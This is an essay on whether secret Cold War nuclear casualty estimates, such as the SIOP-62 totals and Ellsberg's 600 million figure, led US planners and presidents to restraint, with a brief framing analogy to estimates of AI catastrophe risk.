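# Did Detailed Nuclear Casualty Estimates Restrain War Planners, and Would Estimates of AI Catastrophe Restrain Anyone?

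## What were the casualty estimates, and what would count as restraint?

In nuclear planning, a casualty estimate is the calculated number of people who would be killed, or killed and injured, in a specified attack. American officials began making these estimates in the late 1940s and kept nearly all of them secret for decades. Burr (2023), a historian at the National Security Archive, a research group that presses the government to declassify records, traces the totals from millions of dead in the first atomic plans to scores of millions by the mid-1950s, when the hydrogen bomb entered the arsenal. Presidents heard the totals in briefings, but it is much harder to establish what, if anything, they did differently as a result.

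People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, because prominent researchers and heads of AI companies estimate the probability that the technology will kill very large numbers of people, while the companies keep building it. The nuclear case has a long declassified record of what officials did when they had casualty estimates, which AI does not yet have.

### Who wrote the plan and who counted the dead

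From 1961 to 2003 the American plan for general nuclear war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version, SIOP-62, was named for fiscal year 1962. Before it, several commands drew up their own atomic plans. The largest command was the Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles. A review in March 1960 found that SAC forces covered only about half of the scheduled targets. Commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific covered the rest, and often more than one had an interest in the same target. These details come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy.

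The services fought over who should write a combined plan. The Navy wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the armed services, to keep direct control of the plan, and the Air Force wanted SAC to write it. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr 2004) documents the dispute up to August 1960, when President Eisenhower backed his secretary of defense, Thomas Gates. A new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff would write the plan at SAC headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, with SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, as its director. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) notes that officers from every service joined the staff, but most came from SAC.

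Eisenhower approved the general approach in February 1960, before the plan was drawn up. He accepted the "optimum mix", a combined list of military and urban-industrial targets, and a minimum 75 percent assurance that a weapon would reach each bomb release point. The Joint Chiefs issued the targeting policy, and planners in Omaha narrowed a catalog of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, which they covered with 1,060 aiming points. The Joint Chiefs and Gates approved the finished plan on 2 December 1960, after a review that lasted only weeks, and it took effect in April 1961.

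Three bodies estimated the results of a nuclear war. The planning staff produced figures for its own plan, and the Joint Chiefs drew on that plan to answer questions from the White House. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee (NESC), a small secret group under the National Security Council, had no part in writing war plans. Each year it imagined a US-Soviet nuclear war a few years ahead and reported what both sides would lose. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) covers the NESC from its founding in 1955 to early 1965, when it was abolished at the urging of Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara.

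The writer Fred Kaplan took the planning staff's totals below from Navy files. The Joint Chiefs' totals come from a June 1961 report on Berlin, which Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) made widely known. The "alert force" is the part of the arsenal that commanders kept ready for quick launch.

| Estimate | Attack assumed | People killed | Where, and over what period | Source |
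|---|---|---|---|---|
| NESC, 1958 | US retaliation in 1961 | 196 million | Soviet Union, China and allies; 30 days | National Security Archive |
| NESC, 1961 | US retaliation in 1963 | 67 million and 76 million | Soviet Union and China respectively; one month | National Security Archive |
| Planning staff | SIOP-62, alert force | 175 million | Soviet Union and China; period unstated | Burr |
| Planning staff | SIOP-62, full force | 285 million | Soviet Union and China; period unstated | Burr |
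| JCS, June 1961 | SIOP-62, alert force | About 80 million | Soviet Union; period unstated | Unredacted |
| JCS, June 1961 | SIOP-62, full force | 108 million and 104 million | Soviet Union and China respectively; period unstated | Unredacted |

The rows measure different things, and even a single row can be inconsistent. The Joint Chiefs gave the Soviet toll from the full force as 54 percent of the population, but 108 million is about half of the 217 million they started from. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs gave the White House a figure higher than any of these, roughly 600 million, in answer to a question that Ellsberg (2023), then working at the Pentagon, says he drafted.

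### Three ways the war could start

The Joint Chiefs described two ways of executing SIOP-62, retaliation and preemption. In retaliation, the United States would respond to a Soviet attack. With only 15 minutes' warning, it would respond essentially with the alert force, which had 1,004 bombers, missiles and other delivery systems carrying 1,685 weapons. In preemption, the United States would strike first because it believed an enemy attack was imminent. The official definition, which Burr takes from a SAC history of the next plan, was "launching of strike forces in response to unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack on the United States or its allies. With 14 hours or more to prepare, the Joint Chiefs could launch the full force of 2,244 delivery systems carrying 3,267 weapons. Preemption differs from preventive war, in which a country attacks a rival that is not about to strike. Eisenhower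 had ruled out preventive war, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018).

A third way a nuclear war might begin worried the White House in the summer of 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to West Berlin. In the memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961), an aide on the national security staff, pointed out that American plans for Berlin consisted of ground operations of increasing size. If Soviet troops defeated each one, the United States would at some point have to give up or turn a local conventional war into a general nuclear one, even though no Soviet nuclear attack was under way or expected. Kaysen asked whether killing 54 percent of the Soviet population was really an appropriate next step after three divisions had been driven back at the border between East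 and West Germany.

He called SIOP-62 "essentially a second-strike plan", unsuited to that case. Ellsberg, however, told Democracy Now! that the plans he saw were first-strike plans by Eisenhower's order. The two descriptions conflict less than they appear to, because the planners designed SIOP-62 to answer an attack or a warning of one, but a president losing a conventional war in Europe would have had the same plan available. Kaysen was asking the military to start work on alternatives.

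The estimated death toll in both countries depends on how the war is assumed to begin. One reason is that the number of weapons launched varies. By the Joint Chiefs' figures, launching the full force instead of only the alert force would kill about 28 million more people in the Soviet Union. Another reason is that a country attacked first may have fewer weapons left for retaliation. SIOP-62 made no specific allowance for American bases lost to a Soviet attack, so totals taken directly from the plan probably overstate how many people American retaliation would have killed after a surprise attack.

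Who struck first mattered even more for American deaths. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the choice between retaliation and preemption was "the most important factor affecting damage to the US". However, their June report estimated that a preemptive attack would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces, leaving many able to retaliate. Readiness mattered too. The NESC's 1957 study estimated 46 million American deaths if air defenses were on high alert and 85 million if they were not.

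The choice of targets makes the biggest difference. Kaysen sketched a first strike on 88 aiming points, all bomber bases or missile sites, that would open with 41 bombers reaching their targets at low altitude. He thought the initial raid might kill between 500,000 and 1,000,000 people in the Soviet Union, at least a hundred times fewer than the full SIOP. He admitted that the sketch was crude. It assumed that the bombers would arrive undetected and make no gross errors, and it didn't count deaths from the follow-on attacks. Even after a generous correction for all this, his estimate and the one for the full SIOP, made within months of each other for war between the same two countries, would differ by tens of millions of deaths.

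### What deterrence does to the question

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so severe that the attacker expects to lose more than it gains. This complicates any inquiry into restraint, because enemy deaths are part of the threat. SIOP-62 grew out of a study that Eisenhower ordered to find out which kind of retaliation would deter best, and the study's title includes the words "effective deterrence." The NESC's staff compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on the optimum mix. Its listed results for the mix included casualties above 35 percent in the Soviet Union and 15 percent in China. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, took the study to mean that the United States could prevail only by killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. An officer who accepted this reasoning could see a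 rising estimate of enemy deaths as evidence that the deterrent was sound.

So the survival of a terrible plan is poor evidence of indifference to its victims. A president might keep the plan as a threat without intending to order the attack. Deterrence was also an argument for planning less destruction. After Kistiakowsky briefed him on the nearly finished SIOP-62 in November 1960, Eisenhower wanted to "get this thing right down to the deterrence", meaning no more destruction than it took to dissuade Moscow. The estimates also covered deaths on both sides. An official who drew back on learning how many Americans would die was responding to the Soviet deterrent, which is different from drawing back because of how many Russians and Chinese would die.

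### Restraint, and how to recognize it

"Restraint" covers three effects that need separate treatment.

Restraint of plans means a less destructive war plan. In 1974 President Nixon signed a directive that called for limited nuclear options, which were planned strikes much smaller than the full SIOP. Burr counts the huge casualty estimates among Nixon's reasons.

Restraint of forces means a smaller or different arsenal. In 1962 the Air Force proposed building a force capable of a first strike, and McNamara turned it down. He told Kennedy that in a 1968 war about 100 Soviet missiles would survive such a strike and could kill roughly 50 million Americans, even with fallout protection. Kennedy did not overrule him.

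Restraint of use means less willingness to order an attack. In September 1963 the NESC's director told Kennedy that both countries would suffer very severe damage in a full nuclear exchange, whichever struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that preemption no longer offered an advantage. The SIOP still kept its preemptive option, so one kind of restraint can appear without another.

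They can even conflict. Burr writes that Nixon asked for limited options because he believed limited nuclear war was conceivable, or at least a useful threat. A smaller strike would kill fewer people, but a president may also find it easier to order.

That example shows why a change that follows an estimate is weak evidence that the estimate caused it. A convincing case would include a dated briefing at which the official received the figure, a record of his reaction, an order that cites the figure, and a subsequent change in what the planners did. McNamara's 1962 argument comes close because his recommendation includes the number of dead, but officials sometimes cite a figure to support a choice they have already made on other grounds.

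The origin of SIOP-62 is harder to judge. On 20 November 1958 the NESC briefed Eisenhower on a war in which American retaliation struck every city of more than 25,000 people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and killed 196 million people. The minutes record his reply that there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. The evidence for this exchange is unusually good, but historians can read his reaction in two ways. In 2004 Burr took it as a sign that the attack appalled the president. According to a later account by the National Security Archive, Eisenhower thought the level of destruction was about right and objected only to going beyond it.

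Eisenhower's order is even weaker evidence of restraint. He asked for a study of which targets would best deter the Soviet Union, not for a way to reduce deaths. The study led to the optimum mix, which led to a plan in which the Omaha staff often assigned several weapons to one target to reach a 90 percent or higher probability of destroying it. When Eisenhower learned the details, he told an aide that they "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The 1958 briefing did have consequences, but they led to a plan that, at full force, would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. A test for restraint therefore has to cover whether the plans became more or less destructive, as well as whether they changed.

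Horror alone satisfies only the second requirement. Kennedy heard his first NESC briefing on 20 July 1961, and he may have been leaving it when he said to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race." Rusk published the remark decades later. It is evidence of roughly when Kennedy felt horror, but not of what he did about it.

Gaps in the archive are a reason for some caution in the other direction, because an order citing a casualty figure may exist but remain unreleased. No one took minutes at the February 1960 meeting where Eisenhower approved the optimum mix, and the only account to surface is in Kistiakowsky's diary. As of 2014 the government had not declassified any NESC annual report in full. The better-documented episodes are the only ones where a historian can tell whether no one wrote such an order or no one has released it.

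## What did the Joint Chiefs tell the White House in 1961?

The figure of roughly 600 million deaths comes only from Daniel Ellsberg's account of two papers that no historian has found. Ellsberg later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In the spring of 1961 he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute then funded mainly by the Air Force. RAND had in effect lent him to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

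### The question and the two replies

Ellsberg had drafted new guidance for nuclear war planning and hoped Secretary McNamara would impose it on the Joint Chiefs. Officers he knew on the Air Force planning staff were convinced that no one had ever calculated how many people the existing plans would kill. In a 2017 Democracy Now! interview, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled colonels telling him that they had exact figures for targets and aircraft but had never seen the total number of victims.

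Ellsberg (2009) explains in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that he wrote a question to exploit this: if the Joint Chiefs carried out their plans for general war as intended, how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China? He first thought of sending it in McNamara's name, but the White House took it up, and Robert Komer, an aide on the national security staff, sent it in Kennedy's.

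Ellsberg deliberately limited the question to two countries. If he had asked about the whole world, the Joint Chiefs' staff could have hidden that they had no estimate by asking for more time to count the dead in Albania or the Southern Hemisphere. He expected them either to admit they had no estimate or to improvise a number so low that he could easily discredit it. Either response would have given McNamara an advantage in the argument over the plans.

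The Joint Chiefs answered in about a week. Komer showed Ellsberg a single sheet, marked for the president's eyes only, graphing deaths in millions against time in months. A straight line rose from 275 million deaths expected within hours of the attack to 325 million at six months, an arbitrary cutoff. The additional 50 million people would die from injuries and radioactive fallout.

That same morning Ellsberg drafted a second question, asking how many people American attacks would kill worldwide. About a week later the Joint Chiefs sent a table with footnotes. They expected about 100 million more deaths in Eastern Europe. Fallout might kill another 100 million people in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc or China, including Finland, Austria, Afghanistan and India. Ellsberg recalled that fallout from American weapons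 exploding at ground level on the submarine pens at Leningrad would wipe out Finland.

These numbers add up to between 575 and 625 million deaths. Ellsberg rounds the total to 600 million, a fifth of the world's population at the time. It excludes the injured and anyone killed by Soviet retaliation, whom he had not asked about.

### How far to trust the account

Burr calls the documentary record "elusive", but adds that the National Archives still holds unprocessed Pentagon files from the early 1960s, so the papers may yet be found. Ellsberg kept secret documents about nuclear war planning and intended to release them after the Pentagon Papers, but they were lost after his brother hid them.

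In a 2023 post on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein, who had interviewed Ellsberg at length in 2018, considered how reliable Ellsberg's memory was. Ellsberg told him that he had made extensive notes on these subjects in the 1970s, which means that much of what he later published rests on memories he wrote down after 10 to 20 years rather than more than 50. Wellerstein was struck by how readily Ellsberg could give dates, the subject lines of memos and exact wording. He thought Ellsberg probably reported events faithfully as he had experienced them, though that does not guarantee he was right about them, and he wanted other historians to look for corroboration.

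Ellsberg's story has stayed the same. *Source of Pentagon Papers calls for more leaks*, a 2004 report in The Vindicator, has the same question and the same straight line from 275 to 325 million. But Ellsberg may have relied on the same notes each time, so his consistency is weak evidence that the figures are correct. He attributes the estimate to the Joint Chiefs, whereas a 2011 footnote on Unredacted described it as one he had compiled himself.

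The planning staff's own estimate of 285 million deaths from the full force is better support. It covers the same plan and the same two countries, and it falls within Ellsberg's range. According to an unsourced account on Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, perhaps 40 million more would be severely injured. The total is 325 million, the figure at the top of Ellsberg's graph. This could be a coincidence, or both sets of numbers could have come from the same calculation.

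### The June report on Berlin

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1961), a declassified report dated 26 June, is a harder test of whether casualty estimates restrained planners. It contains answers to questions from Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was reviewing Berlin policy for Kennedy. The White House had sent the Pentagon his questions on 13 June, including one about the damage a nuclear war would do to civil society in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union.

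The Joint Chiefs expected the full force to strike 295 Soviet cities and cause casualties among 72 percent of the urban population and 54 percent of the whole population. In China it would strike 78 cities and cause casualties among 53 percent of the urban population and 16 percent of the whole population. These figures included fallout from only the first 72 hours and assumed 60 percent shielding, an allowance for protection from buildings and shelters. They also assumed that at least one weapon would reach every aiming point.

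The Joint Chiefs gave the death tolls as percentages of each country's population, and the familiar totals of 108 million Soviet and 104 million Chinese dead are later conversions. The Chinese total is correct, since 16 percent of 650 million is 104 million, but the Soviet total should be about 117 million, which is 54 percent of 217 million. Someone may have used a rounded Soviet population of 200 million, since 54 percent of that is exactly 108 million. The corrected total for both countries is about 221 million, up from 212 million.

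In military usage, "casualties" normally covers the injured as well as the dead. Kaysen, who had the figures in front of him that September, took the Soviet percentages to mean people killed, and Burr reads them the same way. If the percentages include people who would have survived, the June report predicted fewer deaths than the usual totals suggest, and its estimate is further from Ellsberg's than it appears.

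The table sets out the two estimates by region.

| Region | Replies recalled by Ellsberg (deaths) | Joint Chiefs of Staff, June 1961, full force (casualties) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | 275 million within hours, 325 million at six months | About 212 million as usually converted; fallout counted for 72 hours |
| Eastern Europe | About 100 million | 4,004,000; fallout counted for 72 hours |
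| Western Europe | Up to about 100 million, depending on the wind | No figure |
| Neighboring, mostly neutral countries | At least about 100 million | No figure |

Burr's comparison of the 212 million with Ellsberg's 600 million overstates the disagreement between the two sources, because Ellsberg's total includes about 300 million deaths outside the Soviet Union and China. For those two countries alone, his figures are higher than the June report's by about 30 percent initially and about 50 percent at six months. That gap is still large, but no larger than one might expect between two rough calculations of an unprecedented event.

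The figures for Eastern Europe are much harder to reconcile. In the six Soviet satellite countries, the Joint Chiefs planned to attack only military installations, basically about 165 airfields. An annex by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) breaks down the 4,004,000 expected casualties by country, with 2,636,000 in Poland. The Chiefs put the total at about 4 percent of the region's population, which implies that roughly 100 million people lived there. Ellsberg's figure of 100 million deaths would mean that the attack killed practically everyone in all six countries. That doesn't fit the targeting policy the Chiefs described to Kennedy in September, which called for constraints in the satellites to avoid alienating people who might be friendly and were presumably not responsible for their governments.

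Ellsberg had been right to suspect a gap in the Joint Chiefs' estimates, but the missing figure was for American casualties. They told Acheson that no recent, generally accepted study existed, and that the last annual study by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee would be useful but was not available to them for this purpose. They concluded from earlier studies that the United States would suffer "many millions of casualties" but survive as an organized nation and eventually prevail. Yet they had estimated that the smaller alert force would cause 4,200 casualties in Hungary.

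### Why the two estimates might differ

The most obvious explanation for the difference is the length of time each estimate covered, but this is conjecture without the graph and its assumptions. Kaysen thought the June percentages were probably too low, partly because they covered only 72 hours, whereas Ellsberg's graph covered six months.

The longer period could explain why his figure rose to 325 million, but not why it began at 275 million. A straight-line rise of 50 million over six months would add less than a million deaths in the first 72 hours, for a total of about 276 million. That is still 55 million above the corrected June total and 64 million above the usual one. A straight line is also odd because deaths from injuries and radiation would be concentrated in the early weeks. Perhaps the officers had calculated only the two endpoints and drawn a line between them.

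Different assumptions about fallout could account for the rest, especially in China. The June estimate put casualties at only 9 percent of rural Chinese. China had 650 million people, so raising its toll from 16 to 26 percent would add 65 million and close the whole gap at the start of the graph. The officers who drew the graph could easily have reached a total that high if they assumed that Chinese villagers had less protection from fallout, or that more weapons would burst at ground level.

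The answer to Ellsberg's question may also have been based on more weapons than the June report. The report assumed that at least one weapon would reach each aiming point, while the plan assigned several to many of them, and the Joint Chiefs warned that casualties would vary with the number that got through. The report also left out nuclear forces not committed to the SIOP. Ellsberg had asked about plans for general war, which might have included those forces. By his account, more than a thousand fighter-bombers with hydrogen bombs were within range of the Soviet Union and China. Many of them had targets in the SIOP, but strikes by the others would have added to the toll.

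Kaysen noted that the June estimate for Eastern Europe counted only casualties caused by SIOP forces. Extra aircraft might therefore explain some of the difference there, but they hardly explain a toll 25 times as high. The second reply may have covered a wider area than the six satellites or used far harsher assumptions about fallout, or Ellsberg may have misremembered the number. Leaving out deaths from fire, which Ellsberg says was standard in these official estimates, doesn't help explain the difference because it would have lowered both totals.

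The Joint Chiefs' first reply, roughly 300 million in the Soviet Union and China, is better supported than their second. It is close to the planning staff's 285 million and within about 50 percent of the June report. The second reply, which supplies half of the better-known total of 600 million, has no independent support and conflicts badly with the June report in the one region both cover. The first figure is therefore safer to cite than the total as what the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy.

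### What Ellsberg concluded

Ellsberg had expected that the military didn't know how many people its plans would kill. "The shock was to realize that the Joint Chiefs knew," he said years later in a profile on Bunk, a history website. They had built a system that would kill more than half a billion people, and they reported this to a new president without embarrassment, apparently confident that he would neither fire them nor order them to dismantle it. Ellsberg concluded that such people would carry out the attack if a president, or possibly some other superior, ordered it. He no longer saw any realistic hope that the alert forces on both sides would never be used.

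He was right that officials had counted the dead. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee had been doing so for years, and the colonels who had never seen a total were outside the small group of people who had. The speed of the reply is weaker evidence of earlier counts, because a week would have been long enough for officers to calculate the number for the first time.

The evidence that the Joint Chiefs were unembarrassed is much weaker. Ellsberg inferred it from a graph and a table, and he describes no conversation with the officers who prepared them. A one-page statistical answer to a question from the president would probably look the same whether its author was proud, indifferent or deeply worried. In 2017 Ellsberg told Democracy Now! that they had sent the figure "proudly", but nothing in his description of the papers supports that. An officer who believed in deterrence could also have reported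 such losses without feeling shame or wanting to inflict them. Military opinion was also divided. At about this time, the Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and the Pacific complained that SIOP-62 would cause too much damage and too many civilian casualties.

The June report supports Ellsberg's view of the Joint Chiefs better than the graph does. Acheson had asked what would happen if the plan concentrated on the Soviet Union's nuclear forces and other military targets. The Joint Chiefs replied that this would reduce the harm to Soviet civil society only slightly. They warned that diverting many more weapons from cities and industry might leave the Soviet and Chinese economies able to support the war. They presented this as a drawback and didn't mention the lives the change might save.

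Ellsberg's prediction that officers would obey is plausible, but he had seen stronger evidence for it in 1959, when he watched a practice alert at Kadena, an American air base on Okinawa. At least once a day, pilots there rehearsed racing to fighter-bombers that had to be ready to take off within ten minutes. Crews trained this way would presumably have flown their missions whether or not they had been told the expected number of dead. The graph suggested to Ellsberg that their superiors, who had been told, would also go ahead.

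But willingness to obey an order does not make the order likely, so Ellsberg's argument about the risk of nuclear war also relied on other dangers, such as false alarms, failed communications and the authority to launch that Eisenhower had secretly delegated to some commanders. He had briefed McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, on these dangers in January, before he saw any casualty figure. He knew many of the planners, drank beer with some of the colonels, and considered them conscientious and patriotic.

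Ellsberg's motive limits what the episode can show about restraint. He wrote the question to expose an embarrassing gap in the Joint Chiefs' knowledge, not to find out how a president would respond to 275 million deaths. The Chiefs produced a number, so he did not get the leverage he wanted. Earlier that month he had already drafted the guidance he wanted McNamara to adopt. The replies may have made him more determined, but they cannot have been the original reason for the later revision of the war plan.

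### What Kennedy is known to have done

The graph was addressed to President Kennedy, but Komer showed it to Ellsberg, and Ellsberg doesn't describe Kennedy reading or discussing it. He reports only that Kennedy did not dismiss the Joint Chiefs or order the system dismantled. That doesn't show a considered response to the graph, since Kennedy may have paid it little attention or never seen it.

The use of the June report is easier to trace. Kaysen quoted its casualty percentages in his 5 September memorandum, which argued for an alternative to SIOP-62. Major William Y. Smith, an Air Force officer on the White House staff, condensed the memorandum, and General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, gave Kennedy the shorter version on 19 September. Taylor sent General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a list of questions the same day. Burr (2001), in *New Documents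 from the Kennedy Administration*, thinks the questions came from Taylor's discussion with the president and reflected Kennedy's and McNamara's concerns.

Several of the questions were about who would die, such as whether the military could leave cities out of an attack, or spare China or the satellite countries. Others dealt with a limited first strike, the danger of a false alarm, and hitting the same targets more often than necessary. Six days earlier, the Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy that it was possible to avoid direct attacks on cities, but that executing only part of the plan would involve "grave risks". If the questions were Kennedy's, he had not accepted that answer as final. But he had received only a summary of Kaysen's memorandum, so he may not have seen the casualty percentages.

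On 20 September Kennedy met Lemnitzer, Taylor and General Power, the SAC commander. The brief surviving record contains little that answers his questions. Power feared a Soviet surprise attack. He recommended that, if general nuclear war became inevitable, the United States strike first once it had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy didn't comment on this, but asked his advisers to find out how long the Soviet Union would need to launch its missiles.

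Lemnitzer replied to Taylor in writing on 11 October. He called SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence" and argued that a more flexible plan would require forces that could survive a Soviet attack. Burr interprets the reply as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's proposal, and could not establish whether Taylor told Kennedy about it.

Kennedy was still asking about the plan's victims in January 1962, when he met with the Joint Chiefs and requested details of what the SIOP would do to Poland. Lemnitzer sent him an answer that, according to Unredacted, probably included a casualty estimate. The government had still not declassified the answer in 2011.

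## How were the deaths calculated, and what was left out?

The planning staff in Omaha started with the installations to be hit, chose weapons for them, and then estimated how many people those weapons would kill. Declassified records describe the choice of weapons fairly well but contain much less about how the deaths were counted. In 2004 Burr knew of no released document that detailed SIOP-62's fatality estimates. The fullest account of the usual method comes from three Princeton researchers who described it in the 1980s.

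### From targets to weapons

The staff listed three main kinds of installation: nuclear forces, government and military control centers, and urban industry. According to Unredacted, the staff probably grouped neighboring installations into a "target island" and picked one spot on it for the explosion. This aiming point, officially a "designated ground zero", might cover a munitions factory, a steelworks and a railroad yard in the same city. In late April 1961 the alert force had 725 aiming points, about 130 of them in urban-industrial areas. SAC had won the job of writing the plan partly because of its computers, but a Navy investigation found that SAC used them for less than 5 percent of its targeting work.

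The Joint Chiefs set a damage expectancy for each kind of target, the required probability of damaging it to a stated degree. Censors removed the figures from the released policy. In Burr's reconstruction, the required probability was 90 percent each for severe damage to nuclear forces, moderate damage to control centers, and destruction of half the industrial floor space in urban targets. Some requirements were higher. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained in November 1960 that the figure was 97 percent for 202 aiming points.

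A hypothetical example shows how such goals increased the number of weapons assigned to a target. If a weapon has a 0.75 probability of arriving and then a 0.9 probability of destroying its target, it succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. If each weapon succeeds or fails independently, the probability that *n* weapons destroy the target is 1 − (1 − 0.675)ⁿ, which is 0.894 for two and 0.966 for three. A planner with a 90 percent goal therefore assigns three, because two fall short by about half a percentage point. On average 2.25 of the three will arrive, and there is an 84 percent chance that at least two will.

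The same formula explains a rule that Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, gave McNamara in Omaha in February 1961. York said that lowering the goal from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force required, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. A 90 percent goal allows a failure rate of 0.1, and a 99 percent goal allows 0.01, which is 0.1 squared. Meeting the higher goal therefore takes twice as many weapons, apart from rounding to whole weapons, however effective each one is. A 70 percent goal allows a failure rate of 0.3, which is close to the square root of 0.1, so it takes about half as many weapons as the 90 percent goal.

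The real alert force had 1,706 weapons for its 725 aiming points, an average of 2.35 each, and the full force had 3,240 for 1,060, an average of just over three. (The totals the Joint Chiefs gave Kennedy in September differ slightly because the staff kept updating the plan.) These averages are close to the example's, but the number of weapons per aiming point varied widely. Kistiakowsky thought it excessive to assign five weapons to a Soviet nuclear target in a retaliatory strike, when the bombers or missiles might already have left.

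Officers had reasons for such heavy assignments. General Nathan Twining, Lemnitzer's predecessor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 1959 that prevailing in a general war was so important that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side". Phil Walton, who worked on war-plan computers at SAC headquarters in the 1970s, defended the practice in a comment on Unredacted's post, pointing out that fewer than half of the bombers and missiles of 1961 were on alert at any time. That is a good reason to assign a target to several bases in the full plan, but it explains less about the alert force, whose weapons were already on alert. The better argument there is that missiles could fail and air defenses could shoot down bombers.

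A study by the Defense Atomic Support Agency, the Pentagon's office for nuclear weapons effects, found that the alert force was "meeting but not excessively meeting" its goals for industrial complexes. This did not answer the Army and Navy critics, who complained that the goals themselves were too high. Planners told McNamara that by their criteria a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki would need three 80-kiloton weapons, though the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had a yield of 22 kilotons. According to the official history that Burr (2007) published in *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories*, the staff also planned for an average assurance of 85 percent that weapons would arrive, above the 75 percent minimum the Joint Chiefs had asked for.

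### Deaths as a by-product

None of these goals was a number of deaths. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a summary of later government studies prepared for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes damage to military and economic targets as an "input objective" that analysts chose in advance. In nearly every case, deaths "result only collaterally" from attacks on those targets.

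There were exceptions. Twining's 1959 memorandum recommended "population centers" as a target category. *Declassified Cold War Files Show Disturbing Nuclear Targeting of Population Centers* (Common Dreams, 2015) reported that SAC's study of the weapons it would need for 1959 listed "population" among its targets. The distinction also meant little in practice for SIOP-62's urban targets, because an attack powerful enough to destroy half a city's factory space would kill a great many of the people living nearby.

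Military targeters call useful destruction that they have not counted on "bonus" damage. The term makes sense for a planner who has to guarantee a result, because he credits each weapon only with the effects he can predict at its own target, and anything else it destroys improves his chances. Burke objected that the Omaha staff scored a missed strike as zero, even though "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". McNamara also noticed that if the staff assigned four weapons so that at least one would get through, several would probably explode, and he thought the fallout could be "fantastic".

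The staff also reported results as damage to targets. The nuclear annex of SIOP-63, the next plan, contained "summaries of expected damage, by category, for every attack option", according to a table of contents in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS 5056/314*. In *Response to My Critics* (Eden 2006), the sociologist Lynn Eden describes a later briefing on the war plan. Officers at such briefings rapidly showed slides giving the percentage of each type of target they expected to destroy. When someone in the audience asked, "How many people do you kill?", the briefer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and continued the briefing. The replies to the White House show that death tolls existed, but an official could attend a full briefing on the plan without hearing one.

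### From weapons to deaths

Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, described the method for estimating deaths that, to their knowledge, virtually all government calculations used. An analyst first worked out the blast's peak air pressure at each distance from the aiming point, based on the weapon's explosive power and the height at which it would explode. Records from Hiroshima gave the share of people who had died at that pressure. The analyst applied this share to the number of people living at that distance, and repeated the calculation for every weapon.

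The Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons, while the Omaha staff assumed an average of 3.8 megatons, about 250 times as much. The method included burns only to the extent that they contributed to the toll at Hiroshima. It therefore depended on the assumption that heat and fire would kill no larger a share of people, at a given blast pressure, when the explosion was hundreds of times more powerful.

Fallout needed a separate calculation. A weapon that explodes at or near the ground draws soil into its fireball, and the wind carries the contaminated particles until they settle, many of them within a day. The Princeton group used a Defense Department model and the department's wind records for five altitudes to estimate the radiation dose a person would receive in the open, then divided that dose by a protection factor for shelter. They assigned half the population a factor of 3, roughly that of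 an ordinary house, and the other half a factor of 10, roughly that of a basement.

Suppose the dose in the open was 1,050 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). People with a protection factor of 3 would receive 350 rads, and people with a factor of 10 would receive 105. In one version of its calculation, the Princeton group assumed that 350 rads kills half of those exposed. Half of the people with a factor of 3 would then die, and most of those with a factor of 10 would live. The standard official figure was 450 rads, which gives fewer deaths. A newer analysis of Hiroshima suggested about 220, so the Princeton group also tried 250.

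Blast kills at once or from injuries soon afterward, and radiation sickness kills within about 60 days. Cancer causes further deaths over decades, but the Pentagon left these deaths out of its estimates in the 1970s.

Assumptions about shelter and the height of explosions could change the estimated death toll as much as the choice of targets. In the studies that Atomic Archive's document summarizes, a Soviet attack on American military and economic targets would have killed between 35 and 77 percent of the population if nobody evacuated. The lowest estimate was for an attack with the forces the Soviet Union normally kept on alert, with 90 percent of Americans in shelters. The highest was for an attack in which the Soviet Union had time to ready its forces, every weapon exploded at ground level, and nobody had civil defense shelter.

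### What the totals left out

The staff measured damage by blast alone, so fallout did not count toward the damage goals. Yet a Navy memorandum from October 1960 shows that the planners assumed "all surface bursts", which produce the most fallout. The staff estimated that radiation would exceed the Joint Chiefs' dosage limits, even with rules to minimize surface bursts in Eastern Europe. Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, warned that American weapons "can be a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy". The death estimates did include fallout, but the June 1961 estimates counted only the first 72 hours of it.

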